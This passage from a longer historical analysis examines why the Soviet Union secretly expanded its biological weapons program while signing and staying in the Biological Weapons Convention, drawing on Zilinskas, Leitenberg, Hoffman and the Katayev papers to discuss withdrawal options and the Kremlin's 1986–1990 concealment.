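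Brezhnev's approval still mattered. Zilinskas describes a habit in Soviet government known as "there is an opinion", in which officials who learned that the leader favored a policy carried it out without question. If Ovchinnikov had won Brezhnev over to biotechnology, the military could settle the details of the weapons program itself. The secret edict of 1971 covered the military side, and another in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, so Ovchinnikov's fellow scientists gained from both.

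The testimony about Brezhnev comes almost entirely from discussions of other weapons. Zilinskas estimates that about 90 percent of the material in Hines's study concerns nuclear weapons and their delivery, and notes that the words "biology" and "biological" never occur in its two volumes. He assumes the leadership handled germ weapons the same way. That assumption is reasonable, but it leaves doubt about who made the decision. Zilinskas concludes at one point that the Politburo left it to the General Staff, and later writes that the Politburo made it. Leitenberg names the Central Committee under Brezhnev. These accounts may all be partly true if the generals chose the program and the party's leaders approved it.

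### Six factors, and one that concerns the treaty

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision:

1. The first-generation program gave supporters an institutional base from which to argue for a better one, even though some commanders thought it was ineffective.
2. The Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, and this gave Biopreparat a believable cover.
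3. Influential biologists persuaded Brezhnev and other Politburo members that the country needed the new genetic techniques for weapons, supposedly to match American efforts.
4. The military was inclined to acquire any new military technology that appeared in the West, and under Brezhnev it had plenty of money to do so.
5. The General Staff's analysis of the "correlation of forces", a Soviet term for the overall balance of strength between rivals, suggested that modern biological weapons might be decisive in a war with the United States or China.
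6. The leadership had a high probability of keeping the program secret.

Zilinskas thinks nobody in the General Staff or the Military-Industrial Commission is likely to have objected. Other evidence suggests the armed forces were less enthusiastic than this implies, since some of their institutes still relied partly on classical methods of selecting strains.

Most of the reasons on the list would explain the program equally well if the BWC had never existed, and only the prospect of secrecy has much to do with the treaty. Zilinskas notes that Moscow could not deter an enemy with weapons it kept hidden, and adds that open possession "was not an option" once it had signed. That may be right politically, but it overstates the legal constraint, since Moscow could still have declined to ratify the treaty or withdrawn from it.

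### Who connected the program with the treaty

The scientists explained a good deal about why the Soviet Union wanted new biological weapons, but very little about why it agreed to a treaty banning them. Diplomats negotiated the treaty, while a few officers and scientists planned the program in extreme secrecy. Even within the General Staff, probably only a handful of people knew that an expansion was being considered.

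Zilinskas writes that the biological weapons program had a higher classification than even the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal. If that was the reason, the officials who set the classification knew the treaty would ban the program and planned to continue it anyway.

Brezhnev may have set a general policy that covered both decisions. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union had to go along with the capitalists for a time because it needed their credits, farm products and technology. Meanwhile, he said, it would "continue massive military programs" and be able to return to a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. Zilinskas suggests that a secret biological program would have fit this strategy well and might have reassured critics of détente, the relaxation of tension with the West. The quotation is secondhand and does not mention biological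 weapons, but it offers a reason to sign agreements while building weapons.

Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in his memoirs that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wanted the treaty for its propaganda value, and that the military was content to let him sign because nobody would be able to check compliance. This is the clearest explanation any insider has given for why the Soviet Union signed the treaty while keeping its program, and it describes plain deception. It also fits with Moscow's refusal, reported by Leitenberg, to consider on-site verification in any arms agreement until 1986 and 1987. But that refusal applied to every kind of weapon, so it doesn't prove that Soviet negotiators kept inspectors out of the BWC to protect this program.

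Other diplomats came to the problem later. Victor Israelyan headed the Soviet delegation to the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva in June 1980, when Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with arms control, wrote to him proposing a meeting of scientists on "the BW problem" (Pugwash 1980). He later published *Fighting anthrax*, which he called "a cold warrior's confession" (Israelyan 2002). From his post in Geneva he could see how Soviet diplomats dealt with foreign suspicions, but the leadership had approved the program years earlier.

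### Did Moscow believe that the Americans were cheating?

One possible defense of the Soviet decision is that the officials who made it thought the United States was doing the same thing. The United States did have a biological weapons program before November 1969, so Soviet fears up to then had some foundation. In the Russian archives, the historian Raymond Garthoff found an index entry for a top-secret decree of August 17, 1967, which remains closed. According to Garthoff, whom Zilinskas quotes, the decree reviewed evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological program and called for Soviet preparations to match it.

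After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the KGB continued to tell Soviet weapons scientists in briefings that America had an offensive program. All the scientists from the secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended such briefings. Some found them a crude appeal to patriotism. Officers told scientists at the military institutes about the treaty but said that the Americans were violating it. Biopreparat scientists have claimed that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda* reported the treaty's entry into force without printing the articles that contained the ban.

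These briefings are poor evidence of what the leaders believed. A government that wanted scientists to make illegal weapons would have had reason to tell them that the enemy was doing the same, whether or not it was true. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and the GRU, the military intelligence service, had access to raw intelligence and knew that the Americans had ended their program. But they may not have passed this on. The GRU often gave the General Staff greatly exaggerated figures about American forces, and the generals used them to get money from the Politburo. Brezhnev and his colleagues could have sincerely believed that the American program continued, even if their intelligence chiefs knew it had ended.

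Soviet officials had one chance to see the American facilities for themselves, in August 1972, four months after the convention was signed. Minister of Health Boris Petrovsky led a team of four to former biological weapons facilities that were becoming cancer research laboratories, and afterward complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. Nicholas Wade, who covered it for *Science*, wrote that the conversion had hardly begun and that the visitors saw the building much as the Army had left it. The visit could have made a suspicious visitor more suspicious, but it cannot have caused the expansion of the Soviet program, which the Soviet Union had already approved.

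### The American deception

The United States had also sent the Soviet Union false messages claiming that the American offensive biological program was secretly continuing. Leitenberg describes a disinformation campaign that the FBI and the US Army ran from 1965 to mislead Soviet intelligence and scientists about American chemical and biological research. They sent the messages about the offensive program through a double agent after November 1969. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the campaign ended by the middle of that year. It isn't clear whether the Americans sent a final message to correct the false story or simply stopped.

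In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) identified Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans, as one channel for the false reports, and linked the reports to an increase in Soviet biological weapons work in January 1973. A separate operation used an Army sergeant named Cassidy, whom the FBI had arranged for a Soviet naval attaché to meet in 1959, to steer Soviet chemical weapons scientists into dead-end research. According to a newsletter item reprinted in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff said at a 2001 conference in Princeton that this operation might have spurred the Soviets to make more lethal chemical and biological agents.

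The 2012 history also suggested that the American deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). At the least, the book argued, Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the Americans were doing so.

In 2014, Leitenberg, one of those authors, reached a more limited conclusion. He told a congressional committee that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the BWC. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists from the program. He had also examined Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 and found no mention of the false reports. Soviet intelligence apparently never found a place where the supposed American work could be going on.

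The two conclusions are compatible, because a false report could have increased anthrax production without determining whether the Soviet Union would obey the treaty. But omissions from documents written fifteen years or more after the decision are weak evidence of what persuaded people in 1971. The dates also allow for some influence, since the false messages were sent between late 1969 and mid-1971, when Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote his memorandum and the leadership was considering the program.

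The dates count against Garthoff's suggestion, at least as an explanation for the original decision. By January 1973 the deception had been over for about a year and a half, and the Soviet leadership had probably approved the expansion more than a year before. Soviet officials may have gone on believing the false reports, however, and the reports could still have encouraged a later increase in effort.

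Leitenberg is probably right about the decision to violate. None of the known versions of the 1971 memorandum refers to a secret American program. Ovchinnikov could make his case without one by arguing that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering in the future, a reasonable guess about a rival with the world's best biologists. Smirnov wanted to save his program in any case. Both men had strong motives already, though a false report that the Americans still had a secret program would have made them more persuasive.

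### The grounds for withdrawal that Moscow never used

If Soviet leaders really believed that the Americans were cheating, they had a strong reason to withdraw. A secret American germ weapons program is almost exactly the kind of event that Article XIII describes. Soviet intelligence would not have had to find the program, because a notice of withdrawal requires no proof.

Moscow could have acted even sooner, because the false American messages began more than two years before it signed the treaty and more than five years before it ratified it. A government that expected its rival to break a treaty would normally demand inspections or refuse to join, but the Soviet government opposed inspections and still signed and ratified the treaty.

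This behavior counts against the idea that fear of American cheating drove the decision, but it doesn't show that the fear was false. An accusation might have exposed the agent whose reports supported it. The Americans could also have responded by offering to open their laboratories to Soviet inspectors in exchange for access to Soviet ones. As in the earlier model, a state that expects no restraint from its rival may still prefer to cheat if secrecy adds enough to the weapon's value.

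Fear of an American program can therefore explain why the Soviet Union armed itself, but that fear alone cannot explain why it stayed in the treaty and hid its weapons. Its leaders must also have expected some benefit from staying or some harm from leaving. Shevchenko's account suggests that they wanted membership for its propaganda value and thought it would have no drawbacks.

Soviet leaders may also never have compared the alternatives. In Zilinskas's account, the scientists wanted money, the generals wanted weapons, Brezhnev wanted to avoid military questions, and nobody proposed leaving the treaty or asked what leaving would involve. The files that might record such a discussion are still closed. If no such discussion took place, easier withdrawal terms in Article XIII would have made no difference in 1971 or 1972, because the people who chose the program were not thinking about how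 to leave.

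## What open withdrawal would have cost the Soviet Union

No document found so far shows Soviet officials weighing a notice of withdrawal. In the PBS interview *Dr. Matthew Meselson*, Meselson, a Harvard biologist who has written widely on germ weapons, says that "we don't know what the Soviet thinking was". One of his guesses is that the program continued, known to a small part of the government, much as the American program had run for fifteen years without high-level review.

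We can still estimate what a careful Soviet official would have expected to lose from open withdrawal. The evidence comes from the military properties of the weapons, the American debate of 1969 and Soviet diplomacy. Because the Soviet Union never withdrew, all conclusions about these losses are inferences.

### The value of an unprepared enemy

Biological weapons work best against people who do not expect them. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, calls this reliance on surprise an "Achilles' heel". A cloud of germs is invisible and odorless, an aircraft can release it several miles upwind, and the first symptoms resemble many ordinary illnesses. A country that suspects nothing may not learn of the attack until its hospitals fill up.

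A country that expects a biological attack can do much more to protect itself than one that doesn't. It can vaccinate people in advance, which is impossible against any other kind of weapon. It can stockpile antibiotics, which work against most bacteria if doctors give them promptly, and doctors have several days between infection and illness to do so. It can also watch for unusual outbreaks and fit air filters to important buildings.

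A notice under Article XIII would have given the Americans only part of this advantage. They would have known that they needed defenses but not which ones, because a withdrawing state must explain why it is leaving but need not name its pathogens. Koblentz points out that most medical defenses work against a single agent. Vaccination helps only if the defender knows the agent, has the vaccine, knows whom to protect and has enough time. About thirty pathogens are suitable for a mass-casualty weapon. A new vaccine typically takes eight to ten years to develop, while turning a pathogen into a weapon takes two or three.

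Even after a specific warning, a country may protect only some of the people it means to protect. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States set out to vaccinate soldiers and health workers against smallpox. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had planned to reach.

A withdrawal notice would probably have done more to increase American funding for defenses. Koblentz argues that a government may be unable to fund defenses without reliable intelligence of a serious threat, and American intelligence on the Soviet program was very poor. He quotes a 1970 interagency report that described useful information on Soviet production and stockpiling as "nonexistent". A formal Soviet declaration would have been better evidence than anything the Americans had.

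Open withdrawal would have warned enemies, which would have made the weapons the Soviet Union actually held much less effective. The stockpile never got beyond ordinary strains, and a prepared enemy could have treated or vaccinated against several of them. Zilinskas suggests that scientists could have won over the generals by promising plague that resisted common antibiotics and smallpox deadlier than the natural virus. Such strains would have weakened some of the remedies a warned enemy would turn to first.

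### The wars that Soviet scientists imagined

The value of surprise depended on what the weapons were for. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked all the former weapons scientists they interviewed what that purpose was. None had the clearance to know, but they offered guesses. They said the General Staff planned for five kinds of war, and Zilinskas then worked out how biological weapons might have been used in each.

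| Kind of war | Biological use that Zilinskas infers |
|---|---|
| Sudden, all-out nuclear war | Contagious disease among American survivors |
| Long nuclear war | The same, plus attacks on livestock and crops |
| War in several theaters with limited nuclear use | Attacks on bases, ports and airfields behind the front |
| Major conventional war | Probably none, unless the war went badly |
| Local conventional war | Probably none, unless the war went badly |

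All-out nuclear war worried the General Staff most. Around 1970 its officers thought the United States was ahead in strategic weapons and would come out of a nuclear exchange in better condition. An epidemic among the survivors might offset this advantage. Smallpox kills about 30 percent of those who catch it, and pneumonic plague about 80 percent without treatment. The Soviet population was almost fully vaccinated against smallpox, while the United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, the year it signed the convention. A Soviet withdrawal would have given the United States a good reason to resume vaccination.

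This scenario, however, required a way to deliver the germs to North America in the middle of a nuclear war, and Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. Surprise may have been most valuable in a war for which the Soviet Union never finished the weapon. That would not have been obvious in 1971, when the new program was still only a plan.

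In the more limited war, Zilinskas thinks the Soviet Union would have used lethal agents against military strongholds away from cities, to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. Near towns it might have used agents that sicken without killing, so that advancing troops could take over working ports and airfields. Koblentz quotes John Steinbruner, another American analyst, who suggested that Soviet planners might have had the more ambitious aim of weakening Western European cities enough for an army to occupy them. Either plan would have worked better against unprepared NATO forces, and Zilinskas believes that all the NATO countries were poorly prepared.

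Many of the scientists, however, said that the target was China. In the summer of 1966, an estimated two million Chinese gathered along the 4,300-kilometer border with the Soviet Union to support their government's territorial claims, and the two countries fought there in 1969. General Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Zilinskas reasons that Soviet planners would have avoided smallpox because it could have spread into neighboring countries. He thinks they would have preferred something like Marburg virus, which does not spread easily and kills more than 80 percent of those infected.

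China had not joined the convention, so the Soviet Union got no Chinese promise in return for its own. Staying in mainly helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons program from China. But Marburg had no vaccine or effective treatment, so a warning would have helped China less than it would have helped a country facing plague or smallpox.

Zilinskas concludes that Soviet leaders expected an advantage from powerful weapons that rivals didn't know about and so couldn't defend against. His conclusion is a well-informed historian's reconstruction, and the General Staff's own papers might show that its officers valued the weapons for another reason.

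### Whether the Americans would have rearmed

The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in biological weapons in 1969. According to Meselson, it had a standard lethal weapon based on tularemia and a standard nonlethal one based on Venezuelan equine encephalitis. In 1968 the Army had tested its munitions in the Pacific on animals caged on the decks of ships. Meselson adds that Moscow, in its 1992 account of the Soviet program, acknowledged that the Soviets had known how far behind they were. When the Americans stopped, the Soviet Union had a chance to catch up without competition.

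A notice of withdrawal would have endangered this chance, but perhaps only slightly. Nixon had renounced biological weapons unconditionally more than two years before anyone signed the convention, so a Soviet withdrawal would not automatically have reversed his decision. The United States would also have had to withdraw before it could lawfully rearm, although a Soviet notice would have given it a strong reason to do so.

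The 1969 debate helps show whether Washington would have taken that step. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalog of declassified papers, traces the review from Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird's request to Nixon's announcement in November. The National Security Council staff found that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological warfare. On October 30, a group of senior officials discussed the subject for ninety minutes and asked for seven changes to the main paper.

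Those changes, listed in minutes from the Nixon Library (2019), include a request to define an adequate capability to retaliate with chemical weapons, but no matching request for biological weapons. This is weak evidence, but it fits the two reasons Koblentz and Meselson give for the decision: the United States could already retaliate against a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and American research would show other countries how to make a cheap weapon capable of destroying the United States.

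The officials had considered the Soviet Union. The papers for the National Security Council meeting of November 18 included a briefing by Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, on Soviet chemical and biological warfare. A week later Nixon promised that the intelligence agencies would "continue to watch carefully" what other countries were doing, but he did not say what he would do if they found something.

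A Soviet notice of withdrawal would have weakened one of the two American reasons for forgoing biological weapons. The United States would still have had its nuclear weapons, but it would have been harder to argue that it should avoid pioneering germ warfare once the other superpower was openly doing so.

Supporters of the American program had also used much weaker Soviet statements to their advantage. According to ABC-CLIO, a publisher of reference books, Marshal Georgy Zhukov told a Communist Party congress in February 1956 that a future war would involve bacteriological weapons, which gave Americans a reason to prepare for such a war. The New Zealand Press Association's *Use of Germ Warfare* reported that three years later Major General Marshall Stubbs, the US Army's chief chemical officer, told a House committee that Moscow had "openly stated" that the next war would involve biological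 weapons. Stubbs's branch would have received much of any extra money, so he had an interest in taking Zhukov at his word. A formal notice of withdrawal to every member of the treaty would have given his successors a far stronger case.

Later events suggest that open withdrawal might not have led the United States to resume making biological weapons. In the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* declared that the Soviets had gone far beyond what the treaties on germ weapons allowed, and the United States still did not resume production. But Moscow was denying the charge, and an American president would have found an open withdrawal harder to tolerate.

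A Soviet notice of withdrawal would very likely have led to a large American defensive program. An American return to offensive weapons was possible but less likely. If this is right, the Soviet Union could have left the treaty and kept most of the benefit of American restraint.

Soviet officers may have judged the danger differently. Zilinskas describes their lasting belief in American technological omnipotence, and an officer who held it would have worried about provoking the Americans into a genetic engineering race. But an officer who thought the Americans had never stopped their biological weapons program would have seen no American restraint for a Soviet withdrawal to end.

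### Détente and the Soviet image

The diplomatic damage would have depended heavily on the date. No country could withdraw from the convention before it took effect in March 1975. In 1972, a Soviet government that wanted to keep its program openly would have had to refuse to sign a treaty it had helped to write.

Refusing to sign the convention would have come at a bad time. The signing ceremonies took place six weeks before Nixon arrived in Moscow for the summit at which he and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on strategic missiles. Brezhnev also reportedly wanted Western credits and technology. A refusal might not have wrecked the summit, since France stayed out of the convention without suffering much. But unlike France, the Soviet Union had to join before the convention could take effect.

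More agreements were in prospect. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* includes Helmut Sonnenfeldt's proposal to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a possible chemical weapons agreement during Brezhnev's 1973 visit to the United States. Nixon would have found it hard to defend such a deal with a government that had just rejected a ban on biological weapons.

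By March 1975 some of these stakes were smaller. In January the Soviet government had rejected a trade agreement with the United States because Congress had tied it to freer emigration. But negotiations on strategic arms were continuing, and Moscow was close to winning Western acceptance of Europe's postwar borders. If Moscow had given notice of withdrawal on the day the convention took effect, the notice period would have ended about five weeks before the leaders of Europe and North America met in Helsinki to sign the agreement accepting those borders.

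Détente can't be the whole explanation, because it had collapsed by the early 1980s and the Soviet Union still did not withdraw. Soviet leaders had less goodwill to lose by then, but they also had years of violations to hide.

A withdrawal notice would also have caused trouble because it had to state the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. Blaming the United States would have meant accusing a negotiating partner of germ warfare before the Security Council. Moscow could have blamed China instead, which might have done less harm in Washington, but that would have warned the Chinese, whom many of the Soviet scientists believed to be the target.

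Withdrawal would also have undermined a long propaganda campaign. The Wilson Center's *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* describes how East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland accused the United States in 1950 of dropping Colorado beetles on their potato fields. Accusations of germ warfare in Korea followed in May 1951. By 1969 the Soviet Union was promoting its own proposed ban on chemical and biological weapons at the United Nations, and Foreign Minister Gromyko discussed it with the American secretary of state. After twenty years of describing germ warfare as an American crime, the Soviet government could not easily announce that it needed germ weapons itself.

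The Soviet leadership had once reacted badly to a much smaller admission. Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the defense commissar, said in a speech on February 22, 1938, that the Soviet Union would keep to the Geneva Protocol, but that if its enemies used gas or bacteria, it was "fully prepared" to use them too, on the aggressor's own soil. Western newspapers reported the speech. Zilinskas writes that civilian leaders in the Kremlin considered the speech a gross indiscretion.

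Zilinskas explains that Voroshilov had in effect told the world that the Soviet Union already had germ weapons, when its propaganda held that only ruthless capitalist states had them. The problem was this admission rather than the threat to retaliate, since the Soviet Union had formally reserved the right to retaliate. Zhukov was more careful in 1956, when he predicted what a future war would involve without claiming that the Soviet Union had such weapons.

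The Voroshilov episode is suggestive, but it took place under Stalin, 34 years before the convention, and Zilinskas names no official who complained. Voroshilov also remained defense commissar for another two years, so the indiscretion can't have done him much harm. At most, the episode shows that Soviet leaders disliked admitting that they had these weapons even when possession was legal. A withdrawal notice would have come much closer to an admission than a line in a speech.

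### Giving up deterrence

One could object that secrecy had a serious drawback for the Soviet Union, since a weapon cannot deter states that don't know about it. Koblentz gives two examples. In the late 1960s North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively because it believed that its new chemical and biological weapons would prevent a strong American response. The Americans did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully. In 1991 Iraq kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, which commanders were to fire if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. Israel and the United States learned of this policy only in 1995.

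The usual reply is that the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, as some of its own officers pointed out in the late 1960s. Koblentz adds that germ weapons make poor strategic deterrents even when a state declares them, because their effects are slow and hard to predict and the victim may have defenses. To make the threat believable, a state must also reveal details that help its enemy prepare. The political scientist Susan Martin disagrees, arguing that biological weapons could let even small states deter major powers. But her argument matters most for countries without nuclear weapons.

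The argument that an open biological threat would have added little to Soviet nuclear weapons is weaker for China than for the United States. Soviet nuclear superiority had not kept China from fighting on the border in 1969, and Zilinskas notes that nuclear weapons might have been an inefficient and politically risky response to large numbers of troops crossing at many points. An open threat to use biological weapons might have helped deter such an attack, though nobody is known to have proposed making one.

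Soviet policy on chemical weapons offers a comparison. Danilevich said that the General Staff considered them secondary and meant them only for retaliation, but that the country could not concede superiority to the Americans. Zilinskas describes a Soviet deception effort that led senior American officials to overestimate the Soviet chemical threat. Harold Brown, the US secretary of defense from 1977, expected the Soviet Union to use chemical weapons even if NATO did not.

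Moscow therefore wanted its enemies to overrate its chemical weapons and to believe that it had no biological ones. Soviet officials evidently understood that a visible weapon could intimidate an opponent, yet they hid their biological weapons, perhaps because germ weapons depend more on surprise. But no treaty yet banned possessing chemical weapons, so the Soviet Union could reveal them without admitting to a violation.

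## What Kremlin documents of 1986 to 1992 show about continued concealment

The Soviet files on the original decision remain closed, but some papers from the program's last years are available because one official, Vitaly Katayev, kept them. Katayev was a missile designer who joined the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1974 and worked there on the defense industry until 1990. He then moved to the staff of President Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the country since 1985. Katayev died in 2001, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford University acquired his papers the next year.

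### The Katayev papers

*Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists twenty boxes in the collection. Much of the material concerns missiles and the negotiations to limit them, but a good deal covers chemical and biological weapons. It includes Katayev's notes from meetings in the office of his superior, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the military-industrial complex. David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist, based much of his book *The Dead Hand* (2010) on the papers. He told HuffPost that they record what Soviet officials "were saying to each other" rather than what they put in their speeches.

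Katayev, a missile specialist, started work at the Central Committee about three years after the leadership had probably approved the second-generation program. No one has shown that he had access to the 15th Directorate's own archive, and he chose which documents to keep. The documents on biological weapons that historians have described begin in 1986. They are good evidence of how officials managed a violation they had inherited, but they reveal little about why Brezhnev's government began it.

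### Destroying stocks and keeping the program

Around 1986 the Soviet government began to accept on-site inspection in arms agreements, which alarmed the people responsible for biological weapons. On November 18, 1986, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved a Ministry of Defense proposal to eliminate "the stockpile of biological recipes and industrial capacities for production of biological weapons" at the ministry's own sites by 1992. The recipes were formulas for making the agents. The stated aim was openness under international verification.

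Neither of the historians who have studied this decision sees it as a decision to comply, though it looks like one. Hoffman thinks the ministry meant to move its formulas and factories to Biopreparat, whose civilian cover would hide them better. The ministry had already moved anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan. Leitenberg believes the leadership planned to destroy the stockpiles but keep the rest of the program, which the papers call "special problems". The wording fits either view because it covers only the ministry's sites, not Biopreparat's. In both versions, inspectors would have found less, and the country could still have made the weapons.

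According to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, the Politburo allowed eighteen months to destroy the stocks, but the ministry and Biopreparat won repeated extensions into 1990. Advanced research and production continued throughout. Leitenberg dates the start of destruction to late 1989, but Hoffman describes a large operation in 1988, when the military took more than a hundred tons of anthrax solution from Siberia to Vozrozhdeniye Island and buried it in unlined pits.

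Meanwhile Soviet diplomats were making inspections more likely. On August 6, 1987, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Moscow would accept inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites "without right of refusal." Nikita Smidovich, the aide who wrote the speech, recalled that the heads of the biological program realized inspectors would probably inspect their sites too. On October 2 the leadership ordered faster preparations to hide the biological weapons. The next day, 110 foreign experts arrived at Shikhany, a secret site on the Volga, to see chemical shells and warheads, which the Soviet Union could still lawfully own.

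The fullest record of a discussion is of a Politburo commission meeting in Zaikov's office on July 27, 1989. Shevardnadze attended, along with the heads of the KGB, the General Staff, the 15th Directorate and Biopreparat. Yuri Kalinin, who ran Biopreparat, opened by explaining how cheap biological weapons were. Katayev wrote down four prices, without noting what the money bought: $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological.

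The figures nearly match those in a 1969 United Nations study, cited by Koblentz, which put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometer at $2,000, $800, $600 and $1. Either Kalinin or Katayev seems to have left out a zero. If the UN study was the source, Kalinin, who headed the world's largest biological weapons organization, was briefing his political superiors from a twenty-year-old public report.

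Kalinin then described the cleanup. Biopreparat was altering some plants to pass as makers of civilian medicine, and its staff would tell inspectors that the equipment was for vaccines. He wanted eighteen more months for two further sites. According to the notes, Shevardnadze interrupted to ask, "Violation or not?" He also asked what the cover stories were for, since a chemical weapons treaty would open any enterprise to inspection within a year.

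This exchange comes closer to the legal question than any other yet reported from the papers, but Shevardnadze seems to have been asking mainly about what inspectors would find. Whatever doubts he had that evening, he defended the cover story to the Americans for another year.

### A small step toward openness

Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, and Soviet officials began preparing for questions. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) introduces translations of eight of Katayev's documents, which cover the next ten months.

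The earliest of these documents is a draft memorandum of December 19, 1989, on the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, which Moscow blamed on natural causes. Senior officials had discussed the persistent questions about the outbreak and decided to keep to that story. Yet the draft contains a hint that the nearby military compound might have been involved, so at least some of the people maintaining the story had reason to doubt it.

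On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a draft Central Committee resolution. It proposed that Moscow tell the West it was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak and exchange some information about biological weapons with the United States, but neither proposal included an admission of a violation.

Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later. He denied that there had been any accident at the compound and opposed an exchange with the Americans because it would contradict all Soviet claims that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed away from what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording," and it was removed from the resolution.

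Two members of the Central Committee staff then complained that Karpov should not have circulated the draft at all, because he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. One of them was Katayev, whose papers later exposed the cover-up.

### The protest of May 1990 and the Soviet replies

On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest to Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy. They told him that their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program. Leitenberg dated the protest to mid-March in his 2014 testimony, but the Soviet documents and his own slides place it in May.

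According to Leitenberg's CISSM slides, the two governments wanted to settle the matter without public discussion. As late as January 1993, a British minister told Parliament that the exchanges with Moscow were confidential and that there were no plans to publish them (Hansard 1993).

Gorbachev asked Zaikov for an explanation, and Zaikov replied by letter the next day, with a copy for Shevardnadze. He wrote that by 1985 the Ministry of Defense had twelve recipes and the means for using them. Gorbachev therefore had a written but incomplete admission. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the world. Leitenberg writes in his slides that it contained some disinformation and a claim that the United States was doing the same thing.

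Two days after the letter, Shevardnadze and James Baker, the US secretary of state, drove to a monastery town outside Moscow. In the car, Baker raised the subject and handed him a paper. Baker recalled that Shevardnadze said "he didn't think it could be so," but that he would check. Shevardnadze had attended the commission's meeting the summer before, and Zaikov had just written to him.

The people the protest accused, at Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission, drafted the formal answer to it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, took the text to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," a remark quoted at the start of the CISSM slides.

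Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. Officials met twice in Zaikov's office at the end of that month to prepare a reply for the ministers' meeting in Irkutsk on August 1. Their draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points, *Biological weapons*, both survive. Both contain the sentence "We have no biological weapons." They also limit their assurance of compliance to the present, which is odd for a country that claimed never to have had such weapons.

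The final text is bolder than the draft. In the draft, Shevardnadze was to tell Baker that the political leadership had looked into Soviet compliance. The final version added that the leadership had taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to comply rigorously. It also added an offer of joint research on defense against biological weapons. To make the denial believable, both versions offered visits to any site on the American list and invited American scientists to work there, even though these sites were the most likely to disprove it.

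Gorbachev answered similarly. Hoffman's 2011 slides, also titled *The Dead Hand*, quote his reply to British prime minister Margaret Thatcher in June 1990 that the country apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction." When Baker spoke of a "colossal" program in March 1991, Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or diplomats pressed the two men, without success, to close the program.

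### How each denial made honesty more expensive

A notice of withdrawal in March 1975 would have embarrassed a government that had just ratified the treaty. By January 1990 it would also have contradicted fifteen years of official statements. Yazov objected even to an exchange of information, a much smaller step than withdrawal, because of what Moscow had already told the world.

In the earlier model, accumulated lies can make continued cheating preferable to withdrawal. Consider the state that wants an open weapon and can at first leave without penalty, so that withdrawing yields 6 and cheating yields 4. Suppose each denial adds 1 to the loss from leaving, because a withdrawal notice would expose the old lies, and 1 to the loss from being caught. A state that leaves bears all of this added loss, while a state that keeps cheating bears it only if caught, which happens half the time in the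 example. After four denials both courses yield 2, and after a fifth the state prefers to keep cheating, even though the treaty has not changed.

Yazov's own ministry, however, ran much of the program, so he may have wanted to protect it anyway and appealed to past statements because the argument was convenient. The British and Americans had also made it easier for Moscow to be candid by raising the matter privately. Once they had Pasechnik's evidence, Moscow had almost no chance of keeping the secret from those two governments, although a denial might still keep it from everyone else.

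Moscow had recently shown that it could admit breaking a treaty. In 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that a radar station at Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and explained that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman finds the explanation dubious, because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed a document describing the problem. But it allowed the leadership to confess while blaming other people and an earlier time. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze could have done the same with biological weapons in May 1990. Such an explanation became much less plausible after they had personally denied the violation to Baker and Thatcher.

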